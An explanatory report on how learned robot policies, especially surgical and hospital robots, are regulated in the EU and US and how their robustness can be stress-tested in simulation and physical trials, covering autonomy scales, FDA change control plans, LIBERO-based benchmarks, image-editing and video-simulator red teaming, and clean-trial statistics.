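The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A notified body has to assess every device above class I. Surgical robots are commonly in class IIb. Their makers have to carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a review of clinical data on the robot itself or on a technically, biologically and clinically equivalent device, which can be another maker's. Makers of class III devices and implants generally also have to run a clinical investigation on patients. Makers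 have to keep collecting data after sale. A surgical robot therefore normally needs some clinical evidence in Europe, whereas it may need none in the US.

A robot with a learned policy could fall into Class III under the rule for therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device treats the patient. The regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. A policy that judges from the camera image where a tumour ends, and cuts there, seems to fit this description. The description fits less well if the policy stitches along a line the surgeon has marked, because the surgeon has already made the medical judgement.

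The regulation requires reliable software and protection against foreseeable influences from the surroundings, but it does not specify a stress test for learned policies. A medical device that is also a machine must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than the regulation's own. From August 2028, the AI Act's articles on human oversight and robustness will apply directly to learned medical robots that need assessment by a notified body.

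### Levels of autonomy

Neither risk classification system records how much of the work the robot does by itself. Yang and colleagues propose a scale for this, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled arm that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
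| 1: robot assistance | The user has continuous control, and the robot guides or steadies | An arm that resists when the surgeon moves towards a forbidden area |
| 2: task autonomy | The user starts a task, watches, and intervenes if necessary | A robot that sews a running suture where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot works out a strategy, and a person selects or approves it | A powered artificial leg that senses how the wearer wants to move and adjusts itself |
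| 4: high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates while a senior surgeon supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot needs nobody | A robot surgeon that performs a whole operation, which Yang and colleagues call science fiction |

Other researchers number the levels differently. Lee and colleagues put remote-controlled robots at level 1 and reserve level 0 for operations without a robot. They assign level 3 to a robot that mills bone to a surgeon-approved plan, while *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at level 4. If a regulator set the required tests by level, makers would have a strong reason to argue for the lower level.

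The scale also doesn't account for learning. Lee and colleagues define level 2 as preprogrammed actions that are predictable and reduce variation between operations. A learned suturing policy divides the work between surgeon and robot in the same way, since the surgeon starts the task and watches, but nobody programmed the robot's movements and they are harder to predict. The level also doesn't measure how much harm an error could do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure, and their level 3 includes both a robot that mills knee and hip bones and one that harvests hair follicles.

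### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records, mostly from 2015 to 2023, and identified 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, and found none higher. The level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair. One of the level 2 robots removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map the surgeon has drawn.

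Of the 49 robots, 44 went through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical testing data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots usually had such data, but only seven were above level 1, so the pattern is weak. One researcher did the screening.

The FDA's records described machine learning in only two of the robots, where it helped to align the patient with a scan, move the camera or take measurements. The makers of three more advertised machine learning on their websites, but the FDA's public summaries did not mention it. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why. If the advertisements were accurate, someone reading those summaries could not have known that the robots contained learned models.

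The FDA later cleared more robots that surgeons control directly, such as da Vinci 5 and Versius, both in 2024. That year it also cleared Hydros, the successor to the water-jet robot, with software that uses AI to help the surgeon plan the treatment. In June 2026 LEM Surgical (2026) announced a second 510(k) clearance for Dynamis, a spine robot that can steady a vertebra with one arm while the other operates. The company calls it humanoid, which refers to its torso and arms, not to learned behaviour. None of these robots has a learned policy that cuts tissue on its own.

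In September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what makers of surgical robots should submit. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists its topics, including delay between command and movement, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training. The agency is addressing autonomy separately, at a workshop scheduled for 2 and 3 December. The workshop announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026), describes the aim as learning from users and exchanging ideas about benefits and risks, so requirements for autonomous robots are probably some way off.

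The FDA has dealt with autonomous devices before. In a presentation on them, it cites insulin pumps that adjust their own dose and heart implants that detect and correct an abnormal rhythm. But these devices read a few narrow signals, such as blood glucose, and choose from a short list of actions. Makers can therefore test them across most of the range of signals they will receive, which is impossible with a learned policy that acts on camera images.

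### Losing control, stopping and staying aware

Most of the detailed requirements for stopping a medical robot come from the IEC 60601 family of standards for medical electrical equipment. The general standard, IEC 60601-1, uses the term *essential performance* for clinical functions that would create an unacceptable risk if they were lost or degraded beyond limits the maker sets. The maker must preserve essential performance even when any single part fails. As with machinery, tests that break one part at a time miss the errors a learned policy makes when every part is intact.

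If the risk assessment calls for an emergency stop, a single action must trigger it, and stopping must not create another mechanical hazard. The manufacturer may rely on the stop only if the operator is close enough and reacts fast enough to prevent the harm. This condition is hard to meet with a learned policy. For example, if the operator takes one second to react, a needle moving at 10 millimetres per second travels a centimetre, which is too far when it is beside an artery. Staff must also be able to free the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown or power cut.

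IEC 80601-2-77, from 2019, adapts these rules to surgical robots. If a surgical robot stops while its instrument is gripping tissue, the instrument can tear the tissue as the patient breathes, so the team has to be able to open the instrument, withdraw it and continue the operation by hand.

Rehabilitation robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78, also from 2019. It covers robots that work on a patient's movement and allows for *shared control*, in which patient and robot both contribute to the motion. When someone presses stop, a walking trainer that goes limp may drop the patient, and one that locks may strain a leg in spasm. The standard also addresses *situation awareness*, meaning whether the operator perceives what the robot is doing, understands it and can predict what it will do next. Prediction is the difficult part with a learned policy, because two attempts from the same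 start can differ.

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, gives guidance on autonomy but sets no requirements. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* says the report splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. This split is more useful to a safety assessor than a single autonomy level. With the bone-milling robot, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects or revises it, the robot executes it, and both monitor the result. If a suturing policy executes the stitches and only the surgeon monitors them, the assessor can see that safety depends on a person who has little to do except watch.

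### Updating a learned policy

Developers of learned policies want to retrain them as new recordings come in. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker include a *predetermined change control plan* in the original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission.

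The FDA issued its latest guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, and makers don't need to have a plan. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans under all three routes to market.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarises the three parts of a plan. The *description of modifications* lists what will change. The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. A plan can cover automatic or manual updates, for every device or for a single hospital or patient. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

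In slides for the previous version of the guidance, the FDA explains that the list of changes should be short and specific. For each change, the protocol should specify how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate, how it will retrain the model, what performance the new version must reach, and how the maker will inform users and monitor the device afterwards. In the FDA's example, software highlights possible cancers in live images, and the plan allows the maker to speed it up as long as detection stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission, but the maker would need one to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not mention that change.

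For a policy that sutures bowel along a line the surgeon marks, a plan might list three changes of types the FDA considers suitable:

- retraining on more recordings, to make the stitches more even;
- accepting images from a second model of endoscope;
- adding patients with scarring from earlier operations, if they belong to the approved population but the maker had too little data on them at first.

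Suturing blood vessels would be a new use and would need a new submission.

Testing the updates would be much harder than in the FDA's example. A maker can test new image software by running it on thousands of stored images and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. But a suturing policy's movements affect its later inputs, because each stitch pulls the tissue into a new shape. Stored recordings show only what happened after the old policy's movements, not what would have happened after the new policy's. After each retraining, the maker would need to run new trials in simulation and on artificial or animal tissue, which makes automatic updates hard to justify.

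An update can weaken the surgeon's override even if the stitches stay just as good. If it makes the suturing needle move 20% faster, for example, the needle travels 12 millimetres instead of 10 during a one-second reaction. The protocol would therefore have to limit speed or require a new test with surgeons. It would also need a separate limit for severe errors, because a retrained policy could produce more even stitches on average but pierce the far wall of the bowel more often.

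The plan offers some protection against gradual decline. If each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the last, the policy could be five points worse after five updates. The FDA's slides recommend comparing the device with each change against the device without any changes, and assessing the combined effect of the changes. If another company uses the device as a predicate, it has to compare its own product with the version from before the updates.

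The recommendations on data come closest to a test under changed conditions. In the December 2024 version, the FDA advised makers to use test data that represent the intended patients and surroundings, generally from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. Lighting, cameras and patients differ between hospitals, so testing at new sites does check for distribution shift, but only for the variation that exists at those sites. Makers do not have to introduce changes deliberately, such as smearing the lens or moving the camera, to find out when the policy fails.

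Policies built on another company's general-purpose model raise a further problem because the model's developer, rather than the device maker, may initiate changes to it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA noted this in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. A device maker can avoid the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the model inside the robot, but may not be able to if it relies on an online service. In the paper, the FDA suggests a voluntary scheme in which developers would give it confidential information about their models, though device makers would still have to prove safety themselves. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also asking whether systems that take several steps on their own, with fewer chances for human review, need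 additional evaluation.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as enacted, does not provide for an equivalent plan, but the AI Act lets makers agree on some changes in advance for systems that keep learning after sale.

### Hospital robots that are not medical devices

Both US and EU law define a medical device mainly by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A robot that carries medicines to a ward has no such purpose, so it needs no clinical evidence and no FDA submission, even though it works among the same patients as a surgical robot. EU machinery law covers it instead. In the United States, the general duty clause protects the hospital's employees but not patients the robot injures.

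A robot that is not a medical device can still cause medical harm. For example, a delivery robot can endanger patients without touching anyone if it leaves one patient's medicine at another's bed. Hospitals guard against this with locked drawers and barcode checks, which don't depend on the robot's learned policy.

Whether a care robot is a medical device depends on what its maker claims it does. An exoskeleton that helps a patient walk again is a medical device, while a similar one that helps a nurse lift is work equipment. A robot that fetches drinks and chats falls outside medical-device law, and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, is voluntary.

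Even being classed as a medical device doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. In the EU, powered patient hoists are class I medical devices, which most makers assess themselves. A learned robot that lifts people out of bed could injure a frail patient by dropping them as easily as a surgical robot could by cutting them. But if it counted as a hoist, it and its software would be in class I, and it would need no notified body. Without a third-party assessment, it would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules.

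### The comparison with surgeons

Surgeons also have to show that they are competent before they operate unsupervised. In the United States, a general surgeon trains for at least five years after medical school, gets a state licence and usually takes written and oral board examinations. Each hospital then decides which procedures the surgeon may perform there, often after a colleague has watched the first few, and later reviews the results.

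Yang and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for robots. At level 5, and possibly level 4, a robot would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. The FDA could certify that the robot's design is safe, and the medical profession could license it to operate. Hospitals could add their own permissions, which, unlike device approval, are local, cover particular procedures and are easy to withdraw. For example, a hospital could require 20 closely supervised operations with its own endoscopes before letting a suturing policy work routinely on its patients.

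A good examination result justifies a much narrower conclusion about a learned policy than about a surgeon. Examiners watch a surgeon handle a few cases and infer that the surgeon can handle many others, because human skills tend to carry over. Somebody who can suture under one lamp can suture under another, but a learned policy can fail after a change that small. One advantage of testing a policy is that examiners can repeat the same case a thousand times.

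A flaw in a learned policy can harm patients at every hospital that installs it, not just one surgeon's patients. Retraining can make a policy worse at something it used to do well, so each version would need its own licence. Because a policy cannot lose a licence or face a lawsuit as a surgeon can, responsibility falls on the manufacturer, the hospital and the supervising surgeon. Lee and colleagues note that surgeons already control risk with current level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing and deciding what the robot will do, but they doubt that this will be enough at higher levels. Yang and colleagues warn that surgeons' manual skills may decline as robots take over more of the work, which would leave supervising surgeons less able to finish an operation by hand.

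## Simulation tests that change the conditions

Machinery law and medical-device law do not set a stress test for learned policies, but robotics researchers have built several in simulation. Each test starts with a task the policy can already perform, changes one factor, such as the camera angle, while keeping everything else fixed, and measures how far the success rate falls. Simulation suits these tests because software can generate thousands of altered scenes and a robot arm that moves the wrong way does no physical damage.

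The drop in success rate when conditions change and the success rate that remains are different measures. A policy that drops from 95% to 75% is more sensitive to the change than one that drops from 60% to 55%, but it still completes the task more often. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a set of tests, measures each policy against its own score in unchanged conditions, which is the fairer way to compare sensitivity. A safety standard would probably need to limit both the drop and the remaining failure rate, since a policy that is equally bad in all conditions shows no drop.

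### Seven factors and ten policies

The most widely used of these tests builds on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, whose ordinary test hardly differs from the training. As Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out, the tasks, objects and instructions are the same, and only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts too small to see. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors:

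- camera: up to twice as far away, moved around the scene by up to 75 degrees, or tilted by 2 to 10 degrees;
- starting pose: the arm's joints begin at different angles;
- wording: a language model rewrites the instruction, so that "push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove";
- light: a different colour, direction, highlight or shadow;
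- background: new textures on the walls, floor or table;
- image noise: blur, fog, or distortion like that of textured glass;
- layout: extra objects on the table, or the target object in a new place.

They first ran ten policies under each change. The table gives five of them, with success rates in percent.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
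|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differ by two percentage points on the standard test, but by 55 when the camera is moved. None of the ten policies succeeded in more than 66.4% of runs with a moved camera, or more than 50.3% of runs with a changed starting pose.

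Geometry helps explain the camera result. If a camera is knocked three degrees out of line, an object one metre away appears about 5 centimetres from where it really is. A policy that has learned to move towards a place in the picture will miss by roughly that much. The starting pose probably matters because the demonstrations all began from nearly the same posture, so a different pose puts the arm in positions for which the policy has no examples.

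A camera on the robot's wrist reduces the drop in performance because it moves with the hand and shows the target from close up. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero. Many surgical robots rely on a single endoscope, so their camera setup is closer to that of the OpenVLA-OFT version without a wrist camera.

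The layout results combine the effects of adding objects and moving the target object. Adding objects made little difference to five of the policies, including π0 and UniVLA. Moving the target reduced their performance much more, which suggests that they had partly memorised its usual position. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target, the policy still reached out and closed its gripper on the empty spot.

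The researchers also moved the target object in steps to find where performance breaks down. OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the object was more than about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and the newer π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. Because failure sets in so abruptly, a success rate averaged over small and large displacements is of little use in judging whether the robot is safe to use. A tester would need to increase the displacement gradually and record where the success rate collapses.

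The drop from above 90% to 0% that Zhou and colleagues report occurred in tests that moved objects or altered the task. Changes in wording or in the look of objects lowered scores less, and π0.5 still had a 38% success rate in one group of tasks with moved objects. The result depends heavily on how large a change the testers choose. Zhou and colleagues allow any altered version x⁽ᵏ⁾ of a scene x as long as dist(x, x⁽ᵏ⁾) ≤ δₖ, where δₖ is the largest permitted change in factor k, set so that the task remains possible. For a robot on a ward or a building site, δₖ should come from the operating domain. If the maker allows the camera to be five degrees out of line, the examiner should test to at least five degrees.

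Fei and colleagues turned their seven factors into a public benchmark. They generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or nearly all the policies could solve, and kept 10,030. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6% of the remaining tasks and π0 completed 53.6%. These figures are useful for comparing policies, but they do not estimate how often a robot would fail at work, because the benchmark excludes easy tasks by design. Its five difficulty levels depend on how many of four reference policies solved each task, whereas a safety standard would have to define difficulty in degrees, centimetres or brightness.

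### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less than most other changes. Fei and colleagues suspected that the model might be ignoring the instruction, so they tested OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on the tasks that involve picking out one grocery item and putting it in a basket, and fell substantially only on the tasks with several stages.

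When new instructions named a different object in the same scene, the policy's success dropped almost to zero. Told to pick up the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. Zhou and colleagues also found that the arm made nearly the same movement as before when they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters.

The training data probably explain this. If each scene always comes with the same task, the policy can determine the right movement from the picture alone and does not need to learn to use the words. The effect is not universal. In the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of reworded grocery tasks but only 53.2% of reworded tasks in a group defined by different goals, so wording clearly affected its behaviour in the second group.

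If a policy's movements depend almost entirely on the camera image, spoken corrections may not change them. A surgeon might say "leave that vessel, take the one behind it", or a site manager "not that wall", and the arm would carry on towards the first vessel or wall. This problem may go unnoticed for months because everyone keeps asking for what the robot would have done anyway. None of these experiments changed the instruction halfway through a movement, so the risk to spoken corrections is an inference, but it is strong enough that a spoken "stop" should go to a separate controller and never depend on the policy.

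A standard could include a simple test for this problem. The examiner would put two possible targets in the scene, ask for each in turn, and count how often the robot goes to the right one. The examiner should also try instructions with two parts. In one LIBERO-PRO example, the policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

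### Two changes at once

Real conditions rarely change one at a time. A robot moved to another operating theatre gets a different lamp, camera position and table. Fei and colleagues therefore tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, running each pair 2,000 times, to find out whether the combined effect is worse than the separate effects would suggest.

Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues divide each rate by the total of all four, S, to get the share of successes that falls in each condition. Their "compositionality gap" is the covariance of the two changes among successful runs. Written out, it simplifies to

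Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S².

The gap is zero if the two changes act independently, meaning each removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative if the combination removes more successes than independent changes would.

The policy succeeded in 57.3% of runs with a moved camera and 39.1% from a changed starting pose. If the changes acted independently and the unchanged success rate was 97.1%, the policy should succeed in about 23% of runs with both changes (0.573 × 0.391 / 0.971). The measured rate was 19.05%, about four percentage points lower. The same calculation gives about 51% for a moved camera and a new background, but the measured rate was 37.7%.

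All 15 pairs of changes reduced performance more than they would have if their effects were independent, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 pairs. An examiner who tests one factor at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how well this policy performs after a real move. Fei and colleagues tested only one policy, so the size of the effect may well differ for others.

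### Scores in late 2026

Newer policies do much better. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) tested a version of the policy ABot-M0 trained only on ordinary LIBERO data. It completed 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 variants. It still did worst when the starting pose or camera changed, but completed about 94 to 95% of variants with new backgrounds or lighting. *RoboSeed* ran each variant once, so its results don't show whether a policy would pass the same variant again.

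Some scores are higher. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a worked example of the task along with the instruction and reached 85.1% without training on the variants. In *ΔWAM* (2026), a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change reached 87.8%, so it still failed about one variant in eight.

Success rates differ widely between factors, which the totals do not show. The table adds the policies in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026), and one that Yu, Li and colleagues tested on a fixed sample of 1,506 variants in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026). The figures are success rates in percent. Gaps of a few points mean little because the testing arrangements differ.

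| Source | Total | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.1 | 80.8 | 61.4 | 93.8 | 84.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | 80.0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 72.7 | 41.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 | 89.9 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 69.2 | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | not given |

The policy with the best total has the worst layout score in the table. Leap-VLA performs well when the camera is moved but fails almost half the time when the lighting changes, though lighting changes hardly affected the best policies of 2025. A standard that tested only camera and starting pose, the weak points found in 2025, would miss this weakness. A standard would need to test every factor and set a minimum score for each, because a high average could hide a factor on which the robot fails four times in ten.

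### Training on the test

Makers will respond to a public stress test by training on its variants. Fei and colleagues tried this by further training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs in altered scenes, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

Most of the gain came from the kinds of changes included in training. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training camera angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. Success with changed starting poses, which the training runs did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), which tests changes to a robot's hardware setup, reports similarly uneven results for a policy labelled OFT-Plus, which appears to be this retrained version. In one group of tasks, the policy succeeded 96.6% of the time in the usual setup, 91.0% with a tilted camera, and 58.4% with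 the robot's base moved.

Training on variants can also make a policy worse in standard conditions. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), simply adding moved-camera data raised success with a moved camera from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered success in the standard setup from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training the policy to make the same movement for two views of the same moment gave better results, with 87.2% success with a moved camera and 94.2% in the standard setup. The loss is therefore avoidable, but a maker who reports only the stress-test score could conceal it.

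A robot that tolerates a crooked camera is safer if its camera is likely to be crooked, but a good score on published variants is much weaker evidence that it will tolerate other changes. The examiner could withhold some variants, including every variant of at least one factor, and generate new ones for each assessment. This would add little cost because software produces the scenes automatically. It would also address a subtler problem, which is that developers of policies such as StellaVLA can use the public scores to choose between designs, even though the policies never train on the variants.

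Like ordinary task tests, all of these benchmarks count successes but not damage. Fei and colleagues mention a run in which the arm hit another object, but they did not count collisions. Fan and colleagues set limits on force, tilt and displacement for unaltered tasks. Applying similar limits to the 10,030 variants would show whether changed conditions make robots more dangerous or only less likely to succeed.

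### Predicting failure from edited pictures

Building a simulated copy of a particular ward or site takes a lot of work. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this work by starting from photographs. *Red teaming* means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses before it goes into use.

The method starts with pictures from the robot's cameras at the start of ordinary runs. An image generator edits each picture following a written request, such as adding a person close to the table or changing the light. It produces four versions, and a second model picks the one that best matches the request or discards them all.

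The next step estimates how unfamiliar the edited picture is to the policy. Inside the policy, each picture becomes a list of numbers. The method compares that list with the lists for ordinary pictures and measures the distance to the nearest ones. If the distance is above a threshold, it flags the picture as an anomaly. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. They then predict that

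success rate under the change ≈ 1 − share of edited pictures flagged.

Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time. The threshold then flags 35% of ordinary pictures. If it flags 80% of the pictures with dimmed lights, the predicted success rate in dim light is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a physical robot, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. On average, the predicted and real success rates differed by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. An average error of 19 points is too large for a pass mark, because if the predicted success rate is 60%, the real rate could easily be 41% or 79%. But the method did identify dangers people might not expect. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no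 difference.

That last result shows that the robot still finished its task with a person beside it, but it doesn't measure how close the arm came to that person. The method also uses only the first image of each run, so it will miss a failure that begins later, such as when a drill bit slips or an instrument blocks the view.

The method is probably most useful for deciding which physical tests to run first. Majumdar and colleagues used it similarly, to choose training data. They collected new demonstrations in the three conditions where it predicted the worst performance, and success there rose two- to sevenfold. Success also rose two- to fivefold in conditions for which they had collected no new demonstrations. This is better evidence than the LIBERO-Plus retraining that practice in changed conditions can help beyond the test. It also comes from a physical robot, though from only one of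 the two policies.

### Running a policy inside a generated video

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used the video generator Veo 2 to predict what happens after a robot moves, which a still picture cannot show. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it could generate the images that would follow from the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions. The policy plans its next movements from the generated images, the generator predicts the result, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

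Researchers call such a model a *learned world simulator* because it learns how objects behave from video rather than from programmed physics. To test a changed condition, the team edits the first picture and has the model generate the video from there. The team can add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object without setting up a real table.

The team compared the videos with more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks. For one version, they tested four kinds of change: a new background, a small extra object, a large extra object, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success the most and the extra objects the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence because it covers so few conditions.

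The team also scored how well the simulator ranked the conditions by success rate. For each condition, they compared its real success rate with that of every condition the simulator had ranked on the wrong side of it, and recorded the largest difference, or zero if there were no such conditions. The average was 0.06, or six percentage points, so the ranking mistakes involved only small real differences.

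The predicted success rates themselves were too low. Underestimating success is safer than overestimating it, but an examiner could not assume that the simulator would also underestimate it for a different robot or task. The simulator is therefore more useful for ranking than for certification. A maker can use it to find out which of two versions handles a new background better, and an examiner can use it to decide where to concentrate physical trials.

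Video also shows how a policy fails. When one version was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached instead for a banana, a more familiar object. A hospital would want to know about that kind of error before letting a robot fetch medicines.

The team used the same approach to look for semantic hazards. They generated scenes in which the robot could act safely only by considering both the image and the request, such as a request for "the bottle" when there are several on the table and one is unsafe to handle. The videos revealed potentially unsafe behaviour, and the team reproduced examples on the physical robot. Such a search can prove that a hazard exists without endangering anyone, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence of safety because the generator may never have produced the dangerous scene. Google built the policies, the video generator, the image editor and the model that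 selected the scenes, so the method needs an independent test.

### What the simulators leave out

All seven factors in LIBERO-Plus change the policy's visual input, its instructions, or the starting positions of the robot and objects. None changes how objects behave when the robot touches them, and that behavior is often the source of danger in surgery or on a building site.

Soft tissue stretches, slips and tears, and a tear changes every later step. Bleeding hides the target and limits the time to find it again. LIBERO-Plus can add fog to an image, which resembles dust in the air, but real dust also settles on sensors and gets into joints. Mud changes how far a machine slides when it brakes. A worn drill bit needs more force and may wander from the mark, even though the camera image looks normal.

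Simulators for tissue and soil exist, but each must be checked separately against reality. The Gemini Robotics Team notes that people and non-rigid objects are particularly hard to model in conventional simulators, and that matching a simulator's images to those from a real camera can take months. Generated video looks more realistic, but contact between objects has also been hard for video models to reproduce. A plausible video of a needle passing through tissue would not establish how much force acts on the needle.

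People are even harder to simulate because they react. A patient flinches, a nurse reaches across the robot's arm, and a plasterer who has watched the robot stop fifty times starts to walk closer to it. Adding a still figure to an image doesn't test how the robot handles this behavior.

A policy can also score well in simulation but perform poorly on real objects. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao et al., 2026) reports that its policy succeeded about 98% of the time on LIBERO but only 33.6% of the time on eleven physical tasks, and never succeeded at folding a dishcloth. The physical tasks were different and probably harder, so the gap does not measure the simulator's error. However, it does mean that a LIBERO score is not a reliable forecast of how a robot will handle cloth, and it is even less reliable for bowel.

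### Factors to vary in a theatre and on a site

The seven factors can still serve as a starting list for both sectors. The table below is an illustration and does not come from any standard.

| Factor | Operating theatre | Building site |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Endoscope rotated, inserted at another angle, or from another maker | Camera knocked out of line, or mounted higher on a different vehicle |
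| Starting pose | Instrument already deep in the abdomen when the surgeon hands over | Arm left half extended at the end of a shift, or machine parked on a slope |
| Wording | "That vessel" instead of its name; speech through a mask | Site slang, a second language, or a shout over a compressor |
| Light | Lamp dimmed, or glare from wet tissue | Low sun, floodlights, or moving shadows from scaffolding |
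| Background | Scarring, more fat, or inflamed tissue | Insulation in place of bare concrete, or snow |
| Image noise | Smoke from sealing vessels, a fogged lens, or a smear of blood | Dust, rain, or mud on the lens |
| Layout | Organs shifted by tilting the table, or a swab in view | A new wall, moved pallets, or ducts across the ceiling |

Hospitals and contractors would have to supply the ranges. A hospital could measure how endoscope angles varied over its last hundred gallbladder operations, and the examiner could test angles somewhat outside that range. The list also needs at least three conditions that current benchmarks lack: the material the robot works on, the wear of its tools, and the behaviour of people nearby. Simulation can help examiners choose what to try for these three, but the evidence has to come mostly from physical trials.

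Nobody can test every combination of changes. With five levels for each of the seven factors, there are 35 single changes, 525 combinations of two changes, and 78,125 combinations of all seven. At 100 runs each, the pairs would take 52,500 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a ward. An examiner could test all the pairs in simulation, then choose physical trials from the worst results and from changes that tend to occur together. For example, bleeding smears the lens and darkens the picture, and rain on a building site wets the camera and softens the ground.

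## Trials on physical robots and what they can prove

Tearing tissue, worn drill bits and a nurse reaching across the robot's arm are hard to simulate, so testing how a robot handles them requires a real robot and real material. Each trial takes a person minutes or hours, and some require a live animal. Physical trials are therefore few, which limits what they can establish statistically.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

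Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances in the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes many trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true failure rate could still be as high as 26% after ten clean trials, or 3% after a hundred. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 clean trials, or 1,000 hours of testing if each takes 20 minutes.

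A single failure increases the number of trials testers need to show that a robot's failure rate is below 1%. The table gives the number of trials needed for different numbers of failures.

| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

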